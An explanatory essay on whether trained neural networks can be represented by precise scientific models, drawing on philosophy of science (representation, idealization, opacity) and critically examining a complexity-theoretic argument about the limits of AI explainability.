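# Whether AI Systems Can Be Given Precise Scientific Models, and What the Public Can Understand of Them

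## What would a precise scientific representation of an AI system be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as translating text, recognising objects in photographs and holding a conversation. Most AI systems today contain an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numerical values. The company that builds such a system can write it down exactly, as program code and a list of those values, and can run it any number of times. Yet nobody has a compact scientific model that predicts and explains everything a large system does. Whether such a model is possible is partly a question for mathematics and experiment, and partly a question for the philosophy of science about what counts as a model. The answer limits what anyone can truthfully tell the public about how these systems work.

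### Neural networks and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. A photograph or a sentence first becomes a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common function keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, so a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). That output goes to the units of the next layer. The numbers in the last layer are the network's output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, they are probabilities for which word, or piece of a word, comes next.

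The weights start as random numbers, so the output of an untrained network is useless. To train the network, the developer chooses a set of examples and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. A program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a single unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3 has an output of 0.7. If the desired output is 1 and the loss is the squared error, the slope of the loss is −1.2 for the first weight and −0.6 for the second. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.56 and −0.27, the output rises to 0.85, and the error halves. Training a large model repeats this step many times on billions of weights at once.

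In a rule-based spam filter, a programmer might write a rule that sends any message from an unknown sender containing the word "lottery" to the junk folder, and anyone who reads the rule knows why a message ended up there. In a data-driven system, whose behaviour developers fit to data, the programmer writes the procedure for adjusting weights and supplies messages that people have already sorted, so no line of the program mentions lotteries. The hand-written part can be very short. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes a Python program of about 200 lines, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that both trains and runs a small language model. In a note at the top of the file, Karpathy calls it "the complete algorithm" and describes everything else as efficiency. That is a fair description of the procedure, but most of what a large model can do lies in its weights, which are set by training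 and not written by a programmer.

Data-driven systems still depend on human theory. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that machine learning relies on prior assumptions to draw conclusions from data. Induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, always needs such assumptions, and people supply them when they formulate the problem, collect and curate the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. A developer can therefore explain a good deal about a trained network by pointing to those choices, but they don't show how the finished weights turn a particular input into a particular output.

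### What makes one thing a model of another

A scientific representation is a model that stands for a real system, its target, and lets its user draw conclusions about that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) calls this surrogative reasoning, in which one reasons about the model and applies the result to the target. Declaring that one thing stands for another is not enough to make this possible. A diner can declare that the salt shaker represents Madagascar, but nobody will learn anything about Madagascar by studying the shaker. Resemblance is not enough either, because an aeroplane wing resembles a photograph of it just as the photograph resembles the wing, yet only the photograph is a representation.

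The philosopher Ronald Giere dealt with this by including the user in the definition. In his account, an agent intends to use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and specifies in which respects the two are similar and how closely. Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, asks for less, giving only two necessary conditions. The model's established use must direct an informed person to the target, and the model must allow such a person to draw specific inferences about it. If a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens for ships, someone can move the pens and infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. If the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships, that inference is no longer possible, although the stipulation is just as good.

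Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, find accounts based on resemblance and on inference inadequate, and propose one called DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. The Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks that economists used to model an economy, illustrates how it works. The machine denotes an economy. Given a rule that a litre of water corresponds to a certain sum of money, its flows exemplify economic properties, meaning that they display them for inspection. A key then translates these into properties of the real economy, and the user imputes at least one of the translated properties to that economy. The key is perhaps the most useful part of the account for modelling an AI system. A diagram of a network with a box marked "detects French" is of little use until someone states which activity in which units the box stands for,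 and how exact the correspondence is meant to be.

On all of these accounts, an inaccurate representation is still a representation, so scientific representations of AI systems are easy to produce. A graph of a model's error rate against its size is one. The dispute is about how good they can get, and the definitions are of limited help in settling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Jared Millson and Mark Risjord that DEKI cannot distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. If they are right, a representation can meet every DEKI condition and still mislead its user, and only tests against the target will reveal the problem.

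### Precision, accuracy and idealization

Precision, accuracy and completeness are different qualities, as the ideal gas law shows. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and absolute temperature T of a gas through a constant R. OpenStax's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior* uses it to calculate a pressure of 33.5 atmospheres for 3.46 moles of carbon dioxide in a 4.25-litre flask at 229 °C. The more complete van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives 32.4 atmospheres. Working out the ideal gas result to another decimal place gives 33.54 atmospheres, which is more precise but no more accurate. If the van der Waals figure is near the truth, a range of 30 to 35 atmospheres is accurate, though much less precise.

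Neither equation gives the position of a single molecule, so both are incomplete by Suárez's definition. He defines a representation as true if it licenses no inference to a false conclusion about its target, and complete if it is true and also licenses inferences to every truth about the target. Empirical adequacy lies between the two and requires completeness only for what people can observe or measure. Completeness is a very high standard, and the gas law is useful every day despite falling far short of it.

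The law also rests on an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that makes a model easier to use or understand: it treats molecules as having no size and no attraction for one another. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates this from approximation. An approximation is an inexact description of the target. An idealization brings in another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. For a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium with friction coefficient k, the speed after time t is

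v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. When k is small and the fall has only just begun, the term gt is nearly right by itself. To say that the body's speed is gt is to approximate. To introduce an imaginary body falling in a vacuum, for which gt is exactly right, is to idealize. In the same way the ideal gas is a fictitious gas that obeys PV = nRT exactly, and 33.5 atmospheres is an approximation to the pressure in the real flask.

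Some approximations cannot be turned into idealizations. Norton's example is a colony of bacteria, whose numbers follow an exponential law more closely the larger the colony is. An infinitely large colony cannot serve as the idealization, because the law then reduces to "infinity equals infinity" and describes nothing. Theorists of neural networks also take infinite limits, for instance by treating a layer as infinitely wide, so they have the same reason for care.

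A model can also make an accurate prediction because its errors cancel. In another OpenStax exercise, with 21.3 grams of nitrogen in a 560-millilitre flask at 145 °C, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than a tenth of one per cent. The corrections for molecular size and attraction would each shift the pressure by about 2.6 atmospheres, or more than five per cent, but in opposite directions, so the simple law gets the answer right despite leaving both out. A close match between a model's predictions and a system's behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that the model has the workings right, whether the system is a gas or a neural network.

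### The network as model and the network as target

Engineers call a trained network a model, which can cause confusion. A network that forecasts the weather is a model of the weather, while a model of the network would be a theory of how it arrives at its forecasts. People who ask whether science can represent an AI system are looking for such a theory.

The other question is whether trained networks represent the world. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that they do, but only coarsely. (Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.) A network's inputs and outputs stand for features of something real, such as a height in centimetres, and this is enough to give the network a target, the thing it represents. In an ordinary linear regression, nearly every term between input and output also corresponds to some aspect of the target. Duede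 sees no good reason to believe this of a network's inner units and weights, and concludes that scientists are at most justified in treating networks as highly idealized models, most of whose parts cannot be interpreted in terms of the target.

Part of the argument concerns a network that predicts how much heat materials release or absorb when they form. Its developers reported that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers tracked interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede objects that this interpretation assumes what it should establish. Each layer is a mathematical function of the one before, but it does not follow that simple concepts are combining into complex ones. Removing one training example, or simply retraining the network, can also change what every unit contributes,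 which makes it hard to see how a unit could have a fixed meaning.

These arguments show that evidence was lacking as of 2023, though research into the insides of networks might supply it. They also don't address the other question, whether the network itself can be represented well. Suppose an image classifier identifies eagles by the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs, a kind of shortcut that Duede discusses. The network is then a poor representation of eagles, but a researcher who discovers the shortcut has produced a good representation of the network and could use it to predict which photographs the network will get wrong.

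### What "complete" can mean

People who ask for a complete model of an AI system may want a specification, a predictor or an explanation. A complete specification includes everything needed to run the system exactly: the code, weights and settings, plus the training data if the training must be repeatable. A complete predictor gives the right output for every possible input. A complete explanation accounts for all the system's behaviour in terms a person can use.

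Developers already have complete specifications of their own systems, and they can use them to predict an output by running an exact copy on the same input, with the same random choices and the same arithmetic. But each run covers only one input, and many important questions are about all possible inputs. For example, a developer might want to know whether any message would lead a given chatbot to produce instructions for making a weapon. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of just twenty pieces, which is more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many to try. The specification determines the answer, but the developer may have no way to work it out.

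Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both wrote satires about cartographers who make a map as large as the country itself, only for people to abandon it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them to show that a representation need not be a copy. They also show why a copy can fail to explain. Even if the full-scale map is perfect, a traveller who wants the shortest road between two towns has to search it on foot, over the same distances as in the country, and nothing on it distinguishes the features that matter for the journey from the millions that do not. On a small map, the cartographer has already selected those features. An exact copy of a neural network has the same two problems as the full-scale map. Getting an answer from it takes as much computation as getting one from the original, and nothing indicates which of its billions of weights matter for which behaviour.

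A complete copy of an AI system is excellent to experiment on, though researchers still have to do the experiments and build the model. They can stop the copy halfway through a calculation, change a single weight and run it again as often as necessary. Few sciences have such access to what they study. The philosopher Chirimuuta similarly remarks that it would be wrong to call artificial networks literal black boxes, because their builders know so much about their internal architecture, even though the exact route to a given output is often opaque to those builders.

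A representation can also predict behaviour without explaining it, or explain it without predicting every detail. An engineer could train another large network to imitate the original. A perfect imitation would predict everything the original does, but it would be just as hard to read. The gas law helps to explain why a sealed flask bursts in a fire, but it predicts nothing about any individual molecule. An explanation that people can use will usually leave things out. A complete explanation has to include everything that affects behaviour and still be short enough for a person to follow, and it is not obvious that a large network allows both.

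### Two kinds of understanding

"Terms that a person can use" is a vague phrase because people use explanations for different ends. Explanatory understanding is a grasp of why a system behaves as it does. Pragmatic understanding is the ability to predict and control what the system does. A technician who knows that doubling the absolute temperature of a sealed flask roughly doubles the pressure has pragmatic understanding of the gas, and can keep the flask from bursting without knowing about molecules. Someone who knows that faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often also understands why the rule holds. Explanatory understanding does not guarantee pragmatic understanding. Seismologists can explain why earthquakes happen along faults, but they cannot predict the date of the next one.

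Most people who use AI systems have only a pragmatic understanding of them, to varying degrees. An office worker who notices that a chatbot invents references on obscure topics, and so checks them, understands something useful about it. This differs from the understanding of a researcher who could trace the invented references to particular computations inside the network.

American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) warns that nobody can repair a technology they do not understand. If "understand" means being able to explain why the technology behaves as it does, the claim is probably too strong, because developers often correct a fault with further training without finding out which weights were responsible. But they then know only that the fault is gone from the cases they tested. Knowing why it occurred would give them some grounds for judging whether it remains in other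 cases.

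## If every weight is known, what is still not understood?

A developer with a neural network's complete specification can look up any weight and repeat any calculation, but may still be unable to say why the network gave a particular output. Philosophers of science studied a similar problem in computer simulations before they turned to neural networks. They call it opacity, and disagree about what causes it and how much it matters.

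### From simulations to neural networks

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the steps someone would need to know to justify or explain the result. The process is essentially opaque if human nature prevents the person from ever knowing them all. Opacity is relative to the person. For example, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

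Humphreys dates the problem to the 1940s, when scientists began using electronic computers for calculations that no group of people could check step by step. One of his examples comes from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in the mountain of tape it produced without already having those concepts and a rule for calculating them from the molecules. Physicists have both for water. Researchers can get a similarly detailed record of a neural network, but they often lack the concepts to interpret it.

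Humphreys blames opacity partly on the speed of computers. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed doesn't matter, because people can study the code and the logs after the run. The length of the calculation is a more serious obstacle. A network that uses 100 billion weights to produce a word-piece performs at least 100 billion multiplications, which would take a person more than 3,000 years at one per second. Even then, Creel adds, the person might not know how the steps together produced the result, or how much each contributed.

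A definition that only mentions unknown elements doesn't easily cover that last difficulty. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This version suits neural networks better, because people can inspect every multiplication and still be unable to explain why the network produced a given output.

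*Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys, 2017) developed the idea of representational opacity for systems that learn from large amounts of data. This kind of opacity concerns what a system's inner states stand for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains how Humphreys applied the idea to neural networks. In most scientific models, each variable stands for one thing, as P stands for pressure in the gas law. In a network, many units together represent one feature of the input, and each unit helps represent many features.

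For example, suppose that one unit's output is d + o and another's is d − o, where d measures how much a photograph looks like a dog and o how much it looks like an outdoor scene. Neither output has a simple meaning by itself, but half their sum is d and half their difference is o. A researcher who wasn't told this would have to find the right combinations, and a real network has thousands of units or more. Some combinations may correspond to no concept that people have, and Humphreys took seriously the possibility that nobody will ever be able to interpret them. That is a guess about what researchers will find, and it does not follow from the representations being distributed, since d and o are distributed across two units in the example and can still be recovered exactly.

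### What access to the weights removes

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, traces the opacity of machine learning to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the mathematics of very large systems and the way people reason. A bank that published the code and weights of its credit-scoring network would end most of the secrecy. A rejected applicant who cannot program would understand no more than before, and an expert hired by the applicant would still have trouble relating the network's mathematics to human reasoning.

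The bank might still be keeping its training data secret, though publishing a very large dataset also reveals less than one might hope. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-3, small by present standards, learned from about 245 billion words. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through them. ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled images, contained racist and homophobic labels for years before researchers went looking for them.

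Creel asks what a competent person with full access to a system can know about it. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code realizes that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. People can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data even if the code is perfect.

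A neural network involves two algorithms. People wrote the learning algorithm and can read it, as they can in Karpathy's 200-line program. The learned algorithm is whatever procedure the trained network follows to get from an input to an output. With the weights and the input, a person can trace an image through a small network layer by layer and work out how the network will classify it, which gives a fair amount of structural transparency. If the person also has a record of the hardware and settings, run transparency is possible too. But Creel concludes that the learned algorithm still lacks functional transparency, because the trace does not show why the classification succeeded or how much each unit contributed to it.

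The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between two kinds of opacity in deep learning, one about how a network changes its own function in response to data and the other about what it has learned from the data. Researchers can sometimes reduce the second kind without examining the weights. In a particle physics experiment that Boge discusses, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek used a network to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. They then removed information about the particle's mass from the data and measured how much worse the network did. In one version of the physics, it could no longer distinguish these collisions from others. In another, it still did better than guessing until they also removed information about the angles at which the particles flew off. The network had evidently been using the mass and the angles. The method worked because the physicists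 knew which quantities to remove, and a scientist who uses a network to look for something new may not know this.

Researchers with access to the weights can therefore trace individual runs of a model. They still have to deal with the mismatch of scale and work out what the distributed representations mean and what algorithm the model has learned.

### Complete knowledge of training

A developer can have a complete record of how a network was trained and still not understand the training. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this learning opacity. They grant that the learning algorithm, its settings, the source code and the training data together give a complete representation of training. They argue that training is still opaque because it resembles complex systems in nature, such as the weather or an animal population, in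 three ways: it is sensitive to where it starts, it involves feedback, and it depends on its surroundings, which for a network are the training data.

Their illustration of sensitivity to the start is the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for population growth. If xₙ is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the largest possible population, then

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

where r is the growth rate. With r = 4, two populations that start at 0.51 and 0.52 develop as follows.

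| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5100 | 0.5200 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |
| 4 | 0.0254 | 0.0990 |
| 6 | 0.3567 | 0.9180 |
| 8 | 0.3016 | 0.8419 |
| 10 | 0.5305 | 0.9958 |

By the tenth generation one population is near half the maximum and the other has almost reached it. On average a small difference doubles at every step, so a forecaster needs about three more decimal places in the starting value to predict ten more generations. Nobody can count wild animals that accurately. The forecaster will also struggle to confirm the formula, since a correct formula with a slightly wrong starting value can fail as badly as a wrong formula.

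The analogy with nature fails here, as Stein and Raidl acknowledge, because the developer knows a network's starting weights exactly. Repeating the training with the same starting weights, data and arithmetic produces the same final weights. Stein and Raidl therefore claim only that, for networks, sensitivity to the starting weights limits pragmatic understanding of training. Without running the training, researchers often cannot predict even roughly what effect a given way of choosing the starting weights will have.

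Their evidence for this concerns the probability distribution from which a program randomly draws the starting weights, not small changes to individual weights, which would be the counterpart of moving from 0.51 to 0.52. In one set of experiments they cite, two distributions of the same type with different parameters led to test error rates that differed by up to 12%. In another, the choice of distribution determined whether the network learned at all. Stein and Raidl consider a change of parameter small, but admit that this is arguable. Such a change seems closer to a change in r than to a change in the starting population, and changes in r can be easy to analyse. With r = 2, for instance, a biologist can prove without any simulation that almost any population settles at one half.

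### Feedback and data

Training involves feedback because each weight's next step depends on all the other weights. This is true even of the single unit from the earlier example, with inputs 2 and 1 and a desired output of 1. The slope of its loss for the first weight is 4(2w₁ + w₂ − 1). With weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the slope is −1.2, so the first weight increases. If the second weight were 0 instead, the slope would be zero and the first weight would not change. In a network with billions of weights, each weight's change affects the next step of all the others, and researchers have no usable formula for a given weight's final value.

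In the natural sciences, feedback often forces researchers to study a system through a computer simulation, which may itself be opaque. Stein and Raidl find that the analogy fails here too, because a training run on a computer is the real process and doesn't need to be simulated. But if theory can't predict the outcome, researchers have to run many experiments and generalize from them, with the usual risks of statistics. Stein and Raidl cite a critique by Herrmann and colleagues, who found that machine learning experiments are often biased towards the result their designers hope for, concentrate on performance, and use poorly defined concepts. Some published results have failed to replicate. These are real obstacles to understanding, but better experiments would remove a good part of them, and that part is not inherent to neural networks.

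A network must depend on its training data to learn, but this dependence can take surprising forms. Even the order of the examples can matter. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found that a network's accuracy at classifying shapes changed when they trained it on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, altering one training image in a way that people could not see changed the network's predictions for 16 out of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl rightly infer that inspecting the data by eye will sometimes miss effects that matter, but Koh and Liang could still calculate this one. They had found the alteration with a formula that estimates how a change to one training example will affect the finished network.

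Stein and Raidl are more cautious and leave open whether sensitivity to data prevents a unified theory of training. They know of no studies that test whether an explanation of some feature of training still holds when the data or its order changes.

### Is some opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because the three properties are fundamental to learning and removing them would produce a different kind of system. They suggest that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable systems from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". But they also recommend studying training at a coarser level, as scientists do with complex natural systems. Their definition of learning opacity covers both the exact values of the weights and coarse behaviour, such as how fast training converges and what kind of solution it reaches. Their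 arguments for irreducibility are not equally strong for both.

The argument from feedback concerns individual weights. Stein and Raidl themselves point out that biologists can describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall without a formula for the success of each hunt. Sarkar similarly notes that engineers model the flow of water with equations that ignore its molecules. The logistic map also behaves regularly at a coarse level. From nearly every starting value, the population spends about 20% of generations below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. Mathematicians can prove this even though the map is so sensitive to its starting value that they cannot forecast the exact sequence far ahead. A property can therefore be essential to a system without making everything about it unpredictable, so the step from "fundamental to learning" to "irreducible" needs a further argument.

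The arguments from starting weights and from data do concern coarse behaviour, such as whether training succeeds. They show that researchers have few general rules at present, but one of the cited cases suggests that such rules can be found. Kaiming He and colleagues, who ran the experiment in which one distribution of starting weights worked and the other did not, had derived the successful one from theory. If a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with mean zero and variance s², the average square of the sum is ns² times the average square of the inputs. The function max(0, …) then discards the negative half of the sums, which leaves a factor of ns²/2 per layer. With s² = 2/n, signals keep their size from layer to layer. With s² = 1/n, their average square halves at each layer and falls by a factor of about a billion over thirty layers, so very little of the signal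 reaches the end of the network. This calculation predicts a coarse feature of training from the settings alone.

*The Opacity of Descent*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, states the pessimistic view more strongly. It describes optimization as "structurally resistant to predictive intuition" and claims that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find and understand it only afterwards. That claim is about coarse behaviour, but intuition also fails for the thirty-layer network, where a few lines of algebra succeed.

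Stein and Raidl are probably right about individual weights, though few people need to know why a particular weight is 0.0312 and not 0.0313. Whether they are right about coarse behaviour is an open question, and the answer depends on whether training follows laws simple enough to discover, as some theorists now believe. Such laws might not explain what a finished network has learned. Whether a short explanation of that exists is a separate and partly mathematical question.

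### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Scientists often use a network to learn about something else, such as a disease, rather than about the network itself. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle in such cases is link uncertainty, not the network's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about.

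Sullivan begins with a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could stay where it was if at least 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. Which coins move, and in what order, varies from one run to the next, but someone can understand segregation without knowing these details or whether a person or a computer moves the coins. The model could explain why real cities are segregated, however, only if people do move house for such reasons. Until researchers gathered some limited evidence of that about twenty years later, the model explained only how segregation could arise.

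Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- A network that identifies skin cancer from photographs has strong support from outside. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to melanoma, so they can use the network to understand why a mole needs a biopsy. The support has limits, since the developers trained the network mostly on images of white skin.
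- Deep Patient, which learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 disorders, has weaker support. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, apparently because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups and the frequency of tests was therefore uninformative. This suggests that it relied partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, and not only on signs of disease.
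- A network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites has very little. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women when it had to say which of two people was gay. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth.

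The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It cannot show whether opacity matters, because all three networks are supposed to be equally opaque. To argue that opacity doesn't matter, Sullivan has to rely on the analogy with Schelling's model, but anyone can state that model's rule in a sentence, and nobody can do that for what Deep Patient has learned.

Opacity can also make it harder to establish the link. Sullivan accepts that scientists need some indication that a network is using relevant features, and mentions saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such a map could show that a network meant to tell wolves from dogs was relying on the snow behind the wolves. In that case, scientists would discover the bad link by reducing opacity. Physicists can sometimes discover such a problem without examining the network's internals, by removing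 information from the data, but they have to know what to remove.

Sullivan's view does not really conflict with Stein and Raidl's, since Sullivan allows that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a network works. This limit matters when people want to understand the network itself. A doctor may learn something about moles from an opaque classifier, but if a regulator asks why a chatbot gave dangerous advice, evidence about the outside world will not answer the question.

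Even within one science, how much a network's opacity matters depends on what researchers want to learn. In Ratti's example from cancer research, a network sorts tumours into molecular types, and researchers can check those types against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the network arrived at them. If they want to know the biological mechanism that produces the tumours, they have to match parts of the network to genes and processes in the cell. Ratti considers this impossible for networks large enough to perform well. That claim may be too strong, since it assumes that nobody will find a better way to divide such a network into parts.

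## Do mathematical results rule out a simple and exact explanation?

A short explanation of a large network might exist even if nobody has found one. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the mathematical theory of computer programs to argue that a complex system cannot have an explanation that is both short and exact. The main theorem is correct, but its consequences for trained networks are weaker than they may seem, and some of Rao's additional results are wrong as stated.

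### Explanations as short programs

Rao treats an AI system as a function f, which assigns an output to every possible input. An explanation is another function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. There is no agreed measure of what people can interpret, so Rao uses program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For example, a function that answers "yes" when an odd number of its thousand inputs are "yes" has low complexity, because a one-line program can count the "yes" inputs. The choice of programming language matters little, because switching languages changes a function's complexity by at most the length of a translator between them, which is the same for every function.

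Rao then sets a limit of k bits and asks how small the error can be for explanations within the limit:

ε(k) = the smallest error E(f, g) for any g with K(g) ≤ k

The error can be the largest disagreement between f and g on any input, or the average disagreement over the inputs the system receives. Raising k never increases ε(k), because every explanation within the old limit is also within the new one.

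The main theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than f must differ from f on at least one input. To prove this, suppose that g has a program of 1,000 bits and agrees with f on every input. Then the same program computes f, so K(f) is at most 1,000. If K(f) is larger than that, g must differ from f somewhere. The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition of K(f), and it leaves open how often the two functions differ, which could be on only one input in a trillion.

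### Most functions have no short explanation

Suppose a lender's system accepts or rejects loan applications based on the answers to 20 yes/no questions. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible applications, and a function can accept or reject each one, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and each computes at most one function. The chance that a randomly chosen function has such a short program is therefore less than one in 2^1,047,575. For nearly all functions, the shortest exact description is about as long as the full table of a million decisions.

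Allowing some errors doesn't help much. Rao argues that, for a random function, every short program is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Any given program will agree with the function on about half of the inputs, and agreement on three quarters is so unlikely that almost certainly no short program achieves it. With 20 questions, this argument holds for programs of up to about 189,000 bits. Rao claims the result for programs almost as long as the table, which cannot be right, because a program that stores the answers to 60% of the applications and rejects the rest needs about 629,000 bits and will be wrong on only about 20% of all applications.

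### Trained networks are not random functions

The counting argument is about typical functions, so it doesn't settle the question for trained networks. A typical function is effectively random, and its outputs for two inputs that differ in one detail are unrelated, so no network could learn to predict it from examples. A network that does well on new cases must have learned some regularity, at least for inputs like those it was tested on.

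The number of weights is a poor guide to K(f) as well. A program can always list the weights, which gives an upper limit, but the limit may be far too high. For example, if all the weights of a billion-weight network are zero, its output never changes, so a very short program can compute it. A program that contains the training code, the data and the random choices can also reproduce the network exactly, so its length is another upper limit. In laboratory experiments where a program also generates the data, this description may fit on a few pages, however many weights there are.

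Nobody would accept that description as an explanation, because a reader would have to run the training to learn anything from it. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run and whether anyone can follow it. Rao equates it with "the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand the function's behavior", but this seems wrong. A few pages of training code can produce a network that nobody understands, and a telephone directory is easy to understand even though it has no short description.

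It is also impossible to compute K(f) in general, though researchers can look for better upper limits. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) connects the probability in its title with description length. If one in 2^m random settings of the weights behaves like the trained network, then about m bits are enough to pick out such a setting from a list. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that no consistent set of axioms can prove a lower limit on a particular function's complexity above a certain fixed size. So although most functions have no exact description shorter than a megabyte, nobody will ever prove this about a particular network.

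### Inputs that never occur

Rao claims that the average error of any explanation simpler than f must also be above zero, even if some inputs never occur, but there is a counterexample. Suppose one of the lender's 20 questions asks whether the applicant is under 18, and no minor ever applies. Suppose also that f rejects every adult and gives an irregular pattern of answers to the 524,288 possible applications from minors. K(f) is then likely to be about half a million bits, but the program "always reject" has an average error of zero because it is never wrong about an actual applicant.

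The proof fails because it replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with f on the inputs that occur. Rao argues that a short program for this simpler function, plus corrections for the other inputs, would describe f in fewer than K(f) bits, which is impossible. But in the example, the corrections take half a million bits, so there is no contradiction. Rao's statement that a perfect explanation needs exactly K(f) bits therefore holds for worst-case error, but not always for average error.

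This matters in practice because most possible inputs never occur. Nearly all possible images look like the static on an untuned television, and an explanation of how a classifier handles photographs can ignore them unless someone is searching for inputs that make the system fail. For example, a person who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon will try messages that ordinary users never send.

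### Explaining one neighbourhood

An explanation may also be local, covering only inputs close to a particular case. Rao compares local and global explanations for smooth functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. Suppose a credit score changes by at most 2 points for every €100 of income, and an applicant scores 640. Then "the score is about 640" is a short explanation that is accurate to within 10 points for every income within €500 of the applicant's.

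Rao builds a global explanation by dividing the whole space of inputs into a grid and storing one value for each cell. With 20 inputs and ten divisions of each, the grid has 10²⁰ cells. Rao shows that far fewer cells are needed if the real data vary in only a few independent ways, because the grid then has to cover only those. But a grid is just one way to describe a function, so its size is an upper limit on the complexity needed. For example, a weighted sum of 20 inputs is also smooth and can be written on one line.

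Rao concludes that local explanations stay very short even in larger neighbourhoods, where a single value is no longer accurate enough. The proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and has a program return the right value for each, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. With ten inputs and a neighbourhood ten times too wide for a single value, there could be about ten billion regions. The proof supports this result only for small neighbourhoods, where a single value is accurate enough but explains little, because the applicant can learn the score from it but not what would raise it.

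### The "regulatory impossibility" theorem

Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The argument works only if the error becomes substantial as K(f) rises further above what people can understand. However, the bound Rao uses doesn't grow with this gap. It is the smallest amount by which any single output could be wrong. This shows only that at least one answer is wrong for a yes/no system, and the bound is zero for a system that outputs a number on a continuous scale.

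The gap can grow without any increase in the average error. Suppose a system with 40 yes/no inputs follows a one-line rule except on one input in a million, and the exceptions follow no pattern. Listing the exceptions takes about 23 million bits. With 50 inputs, the list takes about 24 billion bits, but the one-line rule is still right on 99.9999% of inputs. Whether the error is negligible depends on what happens in the exceptional cases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

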